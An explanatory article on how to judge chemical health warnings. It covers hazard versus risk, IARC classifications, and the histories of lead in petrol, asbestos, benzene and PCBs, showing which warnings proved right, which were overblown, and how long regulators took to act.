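# Which chemical warnings proved right, which were overblown, and what that teaches about judging warnings about new technology

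## When does a chemical warning count as right?

A chemical warning is a public claim that a named substance causes a named harm at exposures that occur or will occur. Since the 1920s doctors, scientists, officials and campaigners have issued such warnings about hundreds of substances, among them lead in petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT and the sweetener saccharin. Later evidence supported some of these warnings, after decades in which governments did little, and undermined others. People on both sides of arguments about newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, cite this record. Some of their disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what counts as being right. Two writers can accept every study of a chemical and still disagree about whether a warning was right, because one asks whether the substance can do harm and the other asks how much harm it did.

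### Hazard, risk and dose

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk is the chance and size of that harm at a given exposure. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches a person and over what time. A bottle of spirits on a shelf is a hazard, but it poses almost no risk until someone drinks from it. The risk then depends on how much they drink and how often.

The dose-response is the relation between the amount of a substance and the harm it does. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky use alcohol to argue that many substances have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Drinking two gallons of strong liquor within an hour would kill most people. If harm were proportional to dose, one ounce, which is 1/256 of that amount, would kill about one drinker in 256, but it doesn't. The Wildavskys, who are sceptical of much chemical regulation,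 conclude that regulators who assume proportionality exaggerate the danger of small exposures.

The example is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a threshold for alcohol poisoning does not establish a threshold for cancer from alcohol. A table in the same article puts one drink a day at 5 deaths per 100,000 people a year from cancer and other adverse effects (with a note that moderate drinking is also associated with less heart disease). It puts one diet drink a day, sweetened with saccharin, at 1 death per 100,000, and a note adds that the figure is probably zero if a threshold exists. For saccharin, then, whether there is any harm to warn about depends on the assumed shape of the dose-response curve. Researchers rarely observe the effects of such low doses directly. They often give animals large doses and extrapolate downwards, and the Wildavskys point out that statistical models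 that fit the same data can differ by a factor of thousands in the risk they predict.

Latency, the delay between exposure and visible harm, also makes it hard to judge whether a warning was right. Ten years without visible harm is weak evidence of safety if a disease takes twenty years to appear. Alcohol poisoning takes hours, but liver disease and cancer follow years of drinking, so a study of people in their first year of drinking would miss both diseases. Mobile phones raised the same problem. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European report, Hansen and Tickner report that most reviews found probably no health hazard from less than ten years of use, while several expert bodies thought the evidence was too limited to rule out a hazard from longer use.

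### Scoring the claims inside a warning

Most warnings contain several claims about what the harm is, who it affects, at what dose, and how large it is, and each claim can be right or wrong on its own. A claim is *vindicated* if later evidence confirmed the harm at about the exposures and scale claimed. It is *overblown* if later evidence showed no such harm at real exposures, or a much smaller harm than claimed. It is *unresolved* while the evidence has not settled it. A warning is *partly right* if evidence confirmed one of its claims but showed another to be false or greatly overstated.

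In October 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), was about to publish an evaluation of processed meats such as bacon and ham. A Telegraph headline called them "as big a cancer threat as smoking". StatsChat's *Bacon vs cigarettes* (2015) criticized that headline.

The warning that processed meat causes cancer has held up, but the comparison with smoking has not. WHO still affirms in *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) that processed meat causes colorectal cancer. According to The Nutrition Source's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, each 50 grams eaten daily is associated with an 18% rise in colorectal cancer, whereas smoking multiplies lung cancer risk about twentyfold. If, for illustration, 50 in every 1,000 people would otherwise get colorectal cancer over a lifetime, an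 18% rise means 9 extra cases. The same page attributes about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat, compared with 1 million deaths from tobacco.

According to UICC, a federation of cancer organisations, Kurt Straif, then head of IARC's evaluation programme, said that the risk to an individual from processed meat is small, but that so many people eat it that the worldwide effect matters for public health. WHO reports that risk rises with the amount eaten and that the data in the original assessment did not show whether a safe level exists. The headline is therefore partly right. The causal claim is vindicated, the claim about the size of the risk is overblown, and whether a safe dose exists is unresolved.

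The newspaper headline exaggerated IARC's finding, though. IARC never claimed that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes, as Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* pointed out at the time. Judging IARC by the newspaper's words would wrongly charge it with a false alarm. Critics of warnings can make the opposite mistake by checking only part of a warning. Hansen and Tickner found that some writers alleged a false alarm after clearing a substance of one cancer and leaving out others for which there was documented evidence, or after examining human health and ignoring the environment.

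Once the truth about a particular harm is known, warning and harm can combine in four ways:

| | The harm is real at actual exposures | There is no such harm at actual exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | Correct warning | False positive |
| Nobody warned | False negative | Correct silence |

A false positive treats a harmless thing as harmful, and a false negative treats a harmful thing as harmless. The terms are confusing because some writers apply them to warnings and others to the authorities that received the warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) counts lead in petrol as a false negative because governments failed to act, even though the people who warned about it were right. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so that alarm was a false positive. But health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout,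 so it was not what Hansen and Tickner call a regulatory false positive, a risk that authorities acted on and that later evidence showed, with high confidence, not to exist.

### What the IARC groups measure

People most often judge cancer warnings by IARC's four groups. In the preamble to its evaluations, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer and states that the groups rank the strength of the evidence for a hazard, not the size of the risk. IARC's expert panels weigh studies of people, studies of animals, and mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a substance causes harm. The counts below come from the July 2026 version of IARC's database.

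| Group | Meaning | Usual basis | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people; or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three | 329 |
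| 3 | Not classifiable | All other cases | 498 |

"Sufficient" evidence in people means that the studies ruled out chance, bias and confounding (a hidden third factor) with reasonable confidence. "Limited" means that a causal explanation is credible but the studies could not rule those out. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, and even "strong" mechanistic evidence refers to the quality of the evidence, not the substance's potency, which is why tobacco and ham can both be in Group 1.

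Group 3, which holds almost half of the agents, can be misread in the opposite way. IARC states that the group is not a finding of safety and often reflects large gaps in research. In the terms above, most of Group 3 is unresolved. IARC requires several high-quality, consistent studies across the full range of human exposure before it concludes that studies of people suggest an agent does not cause cancer, and it adds that nobody can ever exclude a very small risk. Hansen and Tickner note that under its older rules, IARC had placed just one substance in a class for agents that are probably not carcinogenic. Anyone who judges a warning overblown must therefore do so without proof. Hansen and Tickner required at least 67% confidence in the evidence of no harm, a fairly low bar, though they also looked for general acceptance among scientists and regulators.

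Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that IARC systematically overstates cancer hazards and so distorts regulation and lawsuits. IARC in effect already answers this in its preamble, where it explains that it names hazards even where risks look low, because exposure may be widespread and nobody has measured it in many populations. That seems a reasonable defence of the classification, but it doesn't do much for a newspaper reader or a juror who takes "carcinogenic, Group 1" for a statement about danger. For scoring warnings, a Group 1 listing supports the claim that a substance can cause cancer, but a warning of a large toll needs separate evidence about exposure and dose.

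### Moving verdicts, prevented harm and forgotten warnings

Even a careful judgment about a warning can go out of date. IARC rated the herbicide atrazine "not classifiable" in 1999, as Common Dreams reported, but moved it up to Group 2A in November 2025 (IARC 2025). The panel had limited evidence in people for one genetic subtype of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence from experimental systems. Someone who listed atrazine as a cancer false alarm in 2000 would have had to revise the entry.

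IARC (2019) lists amitrole, the weedkiller behind a 1959 scare over American cranberries, in Group 3 after a downgrade, and the painkiller phenacetin in Group 1 after an upgrade. The rules for weighing evidence change as well as the evidence itself, and IARC's panels have given mechanistic evidence more weight since 1991. Any verdict on a warning should therefore be dated, and a recent finding of "no harm" deserves less trust when the harm would take a long time to appear.

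A different problem arises when people heed a warning. In the late 1970s American officials considered banning nitrites, the preservatives in bacon and ham, after scientists found that they react in the body to form nitrosamines, known carcinogens. There was no ban, but in 1978 the Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and add compounds that block the reaction. Hansen and Tickner recount that nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines within a year after monitoring began. Two decades later the critics Lieberman and Kwon listed nitrites among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

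By then people were eating different bacon, so their health could not refute a warning about the old product. Nor could the success of the fix confirm it. IARC's later verdict on processed meat is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because the category also includes salted, smoked and fermented meat. The most useful evidence would come from people whose exposure continued: earlier consumers, workers with higher doses, or countries that acted late.

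The warning about acid rain is easier to judge. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, and that more forests might suffer unless emissions fell. Sceptics had held that it posed little or no threat to American forests. The damage already done is firm evidence for the warning, but any further damage that emission cuts prevented can only be estimated.

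The European Environment Agency chose its case studies on the advice of its editors, an advisory board, its scientific committee and an academy of occupational and environmental health researchers, and most of the cases are warnings that authorities wrongly ignored. Hansen and Tickner started from 88 alleged false alarms, most of which came from four works. IARC picks agents to which people may be exposed and for which there is some evidence to assess. None of these collections is a random sample of warnings, so the proportion of IARC's agents in Group 1, 135 out of 1,060, is not a measure of how often cancer warnings come true.

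All of these lists omit forgotten warnings. A warning about a harmless substance that no authority regulated leaves little record, and a correct warning that led a company to drop a product quietly before it went on sale may leave none. Omitting false warnings makes the share that proved right look too high, while omitting correct ones makes it look too low. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, so the share of famous warnings that proved right is a poor guide to the chance that the next one is right.

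### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio can still show whether a feature of a warning is associated with the warning being right. It is the share of true warnings that have the feature, divided by the share of false warnings that have it.

Suppose a collection holds 20 true warnings and 20 false ones. In 12 of the true warnings (60%) and 4 of the false ones (20%), the person who warned had measured the substance in people's blood. This feature has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. Suppose also that newspapers covered 18 of the true warnings and 18 of the false ones. Press coverage then has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish true warnings from false ones, even though 90% of the true warnings had it.

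Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the feature was known gives the new odds. If one new warning in five is right, the odds start at 1 to 4. A blood measurement raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Having no measurement lowers the probability to about 11%, because 40% of the true warnings and 80% of the false ones lack one, a ratio of one half.

The ratio avoids part of the selection problem. If the collector had found twice as many true warnings of the same kind, 60% of them would still have the feature and the ratio would still be 3. This works only if the feature did not help warnings become famous. If blood measurements made true warnings more memorable but not false ones, the collection would overstate the value of those measurements. In a small collection, a few cases can also change the ratio a lot. If the feature had appeared in 10 true warnings and 6 false ones,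 a shift of two cases in each group, the ratio would have been about 1.7.

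## How long were the warnings about lead, asbestos and benzene ignored?

Doctors, chemists and factory inspectors gave the first credible warnings about benzene, asbestos and lead in petrol between 1897 and 1922. Later evidence proved them right, but governments took decades to act. The length of the delay depends on which claim we count from. In 1898 a factory inspector wrote that asbestos dust injured workers' lungs, but nobody yet connected asbestos with cancer. Counting from 1898 to the latest asbestos ban would therefore overstate how long governments ignored the evidence on cancer.

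### Lead in petrol, 1922 to 1965

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted a fuel additive to stop engine knock, which happens when petrol ignites too early in the cylinder. Its chemist Thomas Midgley chose tetraethyl lead, a compound that researchers had evaluated as a possible weapon during the First World War. Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew of that work, warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Needleman and Gee tell this history in detail in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, which is partly a participant's account because Herbert Needleman was a leading figure in the later stages.

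Clark inferred the danger from lead's known toxicity and from where cars would emit it. He had no cases of street poisoning to cite.

In late October 1924, five workers from Standard Oil's Bayway laboratories in New Jersey died within about a week, the first of them after hallucinations and paranoia. Another 35 had severe neurological symptoms, and at least six more workers had died at DuPont and General Motors sites. The deaths proved that tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it, but not whether the much smaller amounts of lead in exhaust would harm pedestrians. The US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to exhaust and reported no risk to the public. General Motors paid for the study, and Ethyl, which made the additive, had the right to approve drafts. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the study had used too few animals for too short a time.

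The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, asked how anyone could control a whole country the way one controls a factory. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of public use should have produced some poisonings if there were any danger, but that is a poor test for a poison that accumulates. The conference barely discussed alternatives, although Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 using fuel that was 30% alcohol.

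An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage and filling station attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but added that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and that the investigation must continue. This conclusion seems defensible given what the committee had measured. The larger failure was that the Public Health Service never did the long-term research and, according to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all studies of tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years.

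Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who directed a Cincinnati laboratory endowed by the lead-additive companies, made the main case that the additives were safe. He found lead in the excreta of factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and concluded that lead was naturally present in everybody and so could not be very harmful at such levels. Critics pointed out that everyone in the factory breathed the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for an unexposed group in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta, and took this as confirmation. According to *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, the industry's trade association also argued that lead did harm only at the blood levels found in outright poisoning, around 80 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dl), and that the body could efficiently excrete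 smaller amounts.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that the lead in everybody was not natural. While working out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, which required uncontaminated samples, he had found contamination almost everywhere. In a 1965 article he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones. The lead in the villagers was typical of the twentieth century, but "natural" should mean the level before people began to mine and burn lead. Kehoe had refereed the article and recommended publishing it because he expected others to demolish it. Patterson's evidence came to include deep-sea fish, ancient mummies and dated slices of Greenland ice. He told a Senate committee in 1966 that nature recycled about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year while industry and transport emitted millions. Needleman and Gee put modern body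 burdens at some 600 times the pre-industrial level, while Needleman (1992), in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, gives Patterson's figure as 1,000 times. Either figure contradicts Kehoe's argument that the villagers' lead was natural.

Patterson had removed the main reason for thinking that typical lead levels were safe, but he had not shown that anyone was ill. He had also explained that earlier studies might have missed the harm because their comparison groups carried a large dose too, which would shrink the difference between the groups. His further claim, that the effects of lead increase gradually with no sharp line between poisoned and healthy people, was still mostly a prediction.

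### Children's teeth and the low-dose dispute

The first American rule came before the study that people now usually cite for it. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters. Lead ruins them, so regulators had a reason to require some unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on people. In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners, on health grounds, to cut the lead in all petrol in stages. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned nobody and that the effects researchers had reported at low doses were not harmful. They won at first, but in 1976 the court upheld the rule, reasoning that action under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

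Evidence that lead harmed apparently healthy children was published in 1979. In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead*, Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues (1979) measured lead in milk teeth, because blood tests mainly reflect recent exposure, while dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, retains lead from earlier exposure. From a population of 3,329 first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, near Boston, they compared 58 children with high lead in their teeth and 100 with low lead. The high-lead group did significantly worse on a standard intelligence test and on measures of speech and auditory processing and of attention, and none of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers also rated 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and behaviour problems became more frequent as the lead level rose.

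Needleman and Gee give the IQ difference as 5 points, which industry called small. A difference of that size would be hard to notice in one child but noticeable across a population. If average IQ falls from 100 to 95 and the spread stays the same, the share of children below 70 roughly doubles, from about 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls by more than half.

Two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, attacked the study. By Needleman's summary, they objected that he had not controlled properly for confounding, had selected children in a biased way, and had run so many tests that some would come out positive by chance. The dispute became a misconduct case in 1991. At an open hearing, Needleman produced the computer code that had excluded children with head injuries, earlier lead poisoning or a home language other than English, and he took this as proof that he had fixed the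 exclusions in advance. The code does show that he applied the same rule throughout, but not when he chose it. A University of Pittsburgh board unanimously found no misconduct in May 1992, and federal investigators agreed in 1994. But Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, reports that the federal investigators also found that he had misdescribed his methods and misplotted graphs, and that they told him to publish corrections.

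In *On Being a Whistleblower* (1993), Ernhart, Scarr and their lawyer, Geneson, argued that scientists have a duty to report such suspicions. Education Week (1992) reported that Ernhart had acknowledged receiving about $60,000 a year in research money from an industry-linked group for about six years. Other researchers' data bear more directly on whether lead lowers IQ than Ernhart's funding or Needleman's errors, neither of which settles the question. By 1992, Needleman counted more than 12 replications.

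In 1980 a British government committee reported that it could reach no clear conclusion about whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence. In 1988 a Medical Research Council group judged the evidence consistent with a small negative effect, but not strong enough to call urban exposure at the time "definitely harmful". Needleman and Gee's chapter includes the criticism that this review looked for proof of obvious harm instead of the lowest dose with a detectable effect. The criticism seems fair, but the effect of lead was hard to isolate, because poorer children tend to have more lead in their blood and poverty also affects test scores.

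In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled individual records from seven studies that had followed children from birth or infancy. An increase in blood lead from below 1 to 10 µg/dl was associated with a loss of about six IQ points, considerably more than the loss from 10 to 20 µg/dl. So the loss was steepest in the range that Kehoe's side had considered harmless. In 1976 the average American child's blood lead level was 13.7 µg/dl.

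Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the team had focused on blood lead at the time of the IQ test because that measure gave the strongest association, which might reflect poorly controlled social factors. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, at first including Ernhart, had agreed on that selection rule before the analysis. This answers the charge that they chose the measure after seeing the results, but it does not fully resolve the concern about confounding. Other critics suggested that the steep curve was a statistical artefact of how blood lead is distributed in the population. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead*, a 2011 review, counters that straight lines fitted separately to the low and high ranges also gave a steeper slope in the low range. It also cites a study of 261 children whose blood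 lead averaged only 1.7 µg/dl, in which higher blood lead was still associated with lower IQ. An effect below 10 µg/dl now looks well supported, though its exact size is less certain.

The phase-out tested whether petrol was an important source of lead in people's blood. Between 1976 and 1980 American refiners halved the lead they used in petrol, and average blood lead fell by 37%. By 2000 the average for children had fallen to 2.0 µg/dl. Food companies and paint makers were also removing lead in those decades, so petrol can't account for all of the fall. But *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, reported that blood lead closely followed petrol lead.

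The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol for cars in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's letter.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had a "sharp glass-like jagged nature" under the microscope and had harmed workers when it hung in workroom air. The European Environment Agency opens its first volume of case studies with her report. Deane had a plausible mechanism and evidence that some workers had fallen ill, but no figures.

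In 1930, E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, an engineering inspector, published figures from a survey of British asbestos textile workers. Of the 363 people they examined, about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and the proportion rose steeply with years in the job. In 1931 Britain introduced its first rules to prevent asbestosis, which required dust controls and medical examinations in the industry. The rules came 33 years after the 1898 warning and about a year after the decisive survey.

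The regulations covered factories that made asbestos products but did little to protect the builders and insulators who cut and fitted them. They also let the industry argue for decades that asbestos had been dangerous under the old dusty conditions but was safe when its use was controlled. Doctors had described lung cancer in individual workers with asbestosis since 1935, but single cases could be coincidences. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of one British factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. Doll also saw signs that the risk was lower for men who had worked fewer years before the regulations. His paper therefore established the cancer risk but not how much of it remained after the regulations.

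Two studies then linked asbestos to cancer outside the regulated factories. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and two colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs, from South Africa's Northern Cape. They connected all but one of the patients with blue asbestos, including some who had never worked with it but had lived near the mines. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported on 632 insulation workers in the New York area who had installed asbestos products but not manufactured them. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, against six or seven expected.

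Defenders of white asbestos, or chrysotile, the most widely used form, still argued mainly that it could be used safely under controls. Britain banned the blue and brown forms in 1985 and decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later. By then, according to the European Environment Agency, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and western Europe could expect 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers over the following 35 years. Because these cancers take decades to appear, most of the exposures that caused them must have happened well after 1930.

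The United States took longer. The EPA banned almost all asbestos products in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in 1991. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but held that the EPA had not shown, as the law then required, that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the danger. Congress dropped that requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, with phased deadlines. By then, chrysotile was the only form of asbestos still imported or used in the country (Field, 2026, *5th Circ. Denies EPA Asbestos Rule Challenges Over Standing*).

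Chemical industry associations challenged the 2024 rule as excessive, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt's opinion (2026), *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had shown standing, a concrete injury that entitles a party to sue. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, but asbestos already in place is still unregulated.

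The ban is less legally secure than the result suggests, because the court never considered whether the EPA had followed the law. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court, with one judge in common, had thrown out a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* compares the likely effect of that ruling with that of the 1991 asbestos decision.

### Benzene

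Benzene is a solvent and a component of petrol. In 1897 the Swedish physician Carl Gustaf Santesson described fatal aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, among young women who worked with benzene in a bicycle tyre factory. In 1928 two French doctors, Delore and Borgomano, reported leukaemia in a worker who had used benzene.

Benzene's role in marrow failure after heavy exposure was hard to dispute, but its link to leukaemia was easier to dismiss because leukaemia also occurs in people who never handle benzene, and a case report doesn't show how many cases to expect. Experts responded by lowering the recommended workplace limit from 100 parts per million (ppm) in 1946 to 10 ppm by 1969, although a 1948 review for the American Petroleum Institute had conceded that the only absolutely safe concentration was zero. In 1974 Muzaffer Aksoy and colleagues reported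 26 leukaemia cases among Turkish shoe workers who used glues containing benzene, and estimated that the disease was about twice as common among these workers as in the general population.

In the decisive study, published in 1977, Peter Infante and colleagues traced 748 men who had worked in the 1940s at two Ohio plants that used benzene to make a rubber film. Seven had died of leukaemia, compared with 1.4 expected from national rates. Although seven is a small number, chance would produce seven or more deaths in fewer than one in a thousand such groups if the expected figure was correct. The study's weakness was that nobody had measured the air consistently in the 1940s, and industry argued that these men had breathed far more benzene than workers did under the 10 ppm limit.

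The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered a 1 ppm limit on benzene as an emergency measure in 1977 and made it permanent in 1978. OSHA reasoned that no one had found a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. Industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to show a significant risk at the existing limit. Under that opinion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well count as significant, but a one-in-a-billion chance plainly would not.

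OSHA then had to estimate how much leukaemia 10 ppm would cause. Robert Rinsky and colleagues returned to the Ohio workers, estimated each man's cumulative exposure and found that the risk of dying from leukaemia rose steeply with exposure. In 1987 OSHA again set the limit at 1 ppm. It estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 1 ppm would still cause about 10.

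William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan calculated in 1989 that benzene exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The range is wide because it was uncertain how much benzene workers breathed and how risk falls with dose. The same uncertainties had delayed the rule. Later work has mostly supported concern about low exposures. In 2004 Qing Lan and colleagues found lower white blood cell counts in Chinese shoe workers exposed to less than 1 ppm than in unexposed workers, though a lower count is not itself a disease.

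### Sick workers, then lower doses

Dating each claim separately gives shorter delays than counting from the first mention of a substance to the last ban, but they are still long:

| Claim | First credible warning | Main study | Rule | Years from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol harms the public | 1922 | 1979 | 1973 (US phase-down) | 51 |
| Asbestos scars the lungs | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 (British dust controls) | 33 |
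| Asbestos causes cancer | 1935 | 1955 to 1964 | 1998 (British decision on white asbestos); 2024 (US) | 63; 89 |
| Benzene causes leukaemia | 1928 | 1977 | 1987 (US 1 ppm limit) | 59 |

Authorities ignored the warnings more in some of these years than in others. Between 1926 and 1965, American health authorities did almost nothing to investigate their own committee's doubts about lead. Officials acted on benzene within months of the main study, but they lost in court in 1980 and then took another seven years to estimate the risk and issue a new rule.

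In all three cases, workers fell ill first. They had the highest exposures, and they shared an employer, so a doctor or inspector could notice several cases of an unusual illness in one place. The public had lower doses and less distinctive symptoms. No physician could have traced an individual child's loss of a few IQ points to leaded petrol, because such a loss has many possible causes.

Once workers had died, few people could deny that the substance was hazardous. Companies and their scientists argued instead that certain exposures were too low to cause harm: street air for lead, a factory with dust controls for asbestos and 10 ppm for benzene. This was a reasonable hypothesis each time, since many poisons do have thresholds. But Kehoe had inferred his threshold for lead from people who were already contaminated, and Hayhurst's evidence that leaded petrol was safe was 27 months without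 visible poisonings. Testing the hypothesis properly required large groups, long follow-up and a comparison group with much lower exposure. Nobody ran such a test for lead until half a century after the refinery deaths.

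## How were the warnings about PCBs and PFAS confirmed?

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are two families of synthetic chemicals that industry valued because they hardly break down. Doctors saw workers sick from lead, asbestos and benzene long before anyone studied the public. Workers who handled PCBs also fell ill early, but the most important warnings about both families came from chemists who found the substances in wildlife and human blood. These findings proved exposure but not harm, so other researchers then had to look for harm.

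### PCBs in factories and wildlife

A PCB molecule has two linked carbon rings with one to ten chlorine atoms attached. American production began in 1929. PCBs insulate well and are hard to burn, so companies filled transformers and capacitors with them. Companies also used PCBs in hydraulic fluids, paints, sealants and carbonless copying paper.

Within a few years, workers were developing chloracne, a severe and persistent form of acne. In 1936 three men died of liver disease after working with a mixture of PCBs and chlorinated naphthalenes, a related group of chemicals. In 1937 Cecil Drinker of Harvard reported liver damage in rats exposed to these chemicals. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* treats those animal tests as a missed warning, and adds that what was known at the outset about the persistence of PCBs was enough to serve as another. This seems fair for factories,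 but Drinker was studying workplace air, and nobody had yet claimed that PCBs would spread through food chains.

That warning dates from 1966. Sören Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, had been measuring the insecticide DDT in Swedish animals with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates the compounds in a sample and records each one as a peak. He kept seeing peaks he could not explain. They also appeared in museum specimens from before DDT was widely used, so they could not be DDT. Jensen took two years to identify them as PCBs. By then he had found them in pike from many parts of Sweden, in a dead eagle, and in his own family's hair.

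Evidence of harm came first from mink. In the 1960s, mink farmers near the Great Lakes found that animals fed on lake fish were failing to breed. Richard Aulerich and Robert Ringer of Michigan State University added PCBs to clean feed and found that two parts per million was enough to severely impair reproduction. In the Baltic, Eero Helle, Jensen and a colleague reported in 1976 that only about a quarter of female ringed seals of breeding age were pregnant, when they expected at least 80%. Many of the others had blocked wombs, and these seals carried more PCBs but also more DDT. Peter Reijnders then fed 12 female seals on fish from the polluted Wadden Sea and 12 on cleaner Atlantic fish. The seals fed Wadden Sea fish had 4 pups, and the others had 10. Wadden Sea fish contained other pollutants as well, so the mink experiments are the clearest evidence that PCBs themselves caused harm.

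### Yusho and the bans of the 1970s

In 1968 people in western Japan who had cooked with one company's rice-bran oil developed severe acne, darkened skin, swollen eyelids and numb limbs. Some women gave birth to babies with dark brown skin. PCBs that the company's factory used as a heating fluid had leaked into the oil. Japan eventually recognised about 2,000 victims of Yusho, or "oil disease". Earlier that year, feed made from the factory's by-products had killed some 400,000 chickens, but officials had not stopped sales of the cooking oil.

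Yusho made PCBs notorious, although they were probably not the main poison. Repeated heating had turned some of the PCBs into polychlorinated dibenzofurans, which are related to dioxin and far more toxic. Electrical workers with as much PCB in their blood as the Yusho victims had much milder symptoms, and in monkeys the dibenzofurans reproduced the disease far better than PCBs alone. A similar poisoning in Taiwan in 1979 also involved both PCBs and dibenzofurans. Children whose mothers had eaten the Taiwanese oil later scored about five IQ points below matched children, but nobody can say how much of that difference PCBs caused. Both disasters are therefore much stronger evidence about overheated PCBs than about the PCBs that most people get from food.

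Governments acted before researchers had settled this. Japan ended production in 1972, and Sweden began restricting PCBs at about the same time. The US Congress singled them out in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and the EPA banned their manufacture in 1979. These laws came 6 to 13 years after Jensen's discovery, compared with half a century for lead in petrol. Counted from when workers fell ill in the 1930s, the delay was about 40 years. Old equipment stayed in use even longer, and the European Union only agreed in 1996 to eliminate it, with a deadline of 2010.

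### Which claims about PCBs held up?

The warning that PCBs harm wildlife proved right at the exposures animals actually had. The warning that PCBs can cause cancer also proved right, and IARC moved them to Group 1 in 2013. Its panel found sufficient evidence that PCBs cause melanoma in people, much of it from studies of workers, and limited evidence that they cause breast cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. As with processed meat, the classification doesn't establish how many cancers are caused by the amounts in ordinary diets.

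The evidence on whether lower doses of PCBs harm children's development is mixed. Joseph and Sandra Jacobson followed 212 Michigan children, many of whose mothers had eaten Lake Michigan fish. In 1996 they reported that the children with the highest exposure before birth scored about six points lower on IQ tests at age 11. In 2005 Kimberly Gray and colleagues reported that, among 894 American children born around the early 1960s, those whose mothers had higher PCB levels in their blood did not have lower IQs at age seven. The second study was larger, but neither could fully separate the effects of PCBs from those of other pollutants and differences between families.

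Regulators have still become more cautious. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable intake for dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs (those that act on the body in a similar way) to a seventh of its previous value, and average European diets exceeded the new limit. The agency relied mainly on a study of Russian boys, in which higher dioxin levels in childhood were associated with poorer semen quality in adulthood. When the researchers also counted dioxin-like PCBs, the association disappeared. Whether PCBs harm people at ordinary dietary doses is best treated as unresolved.

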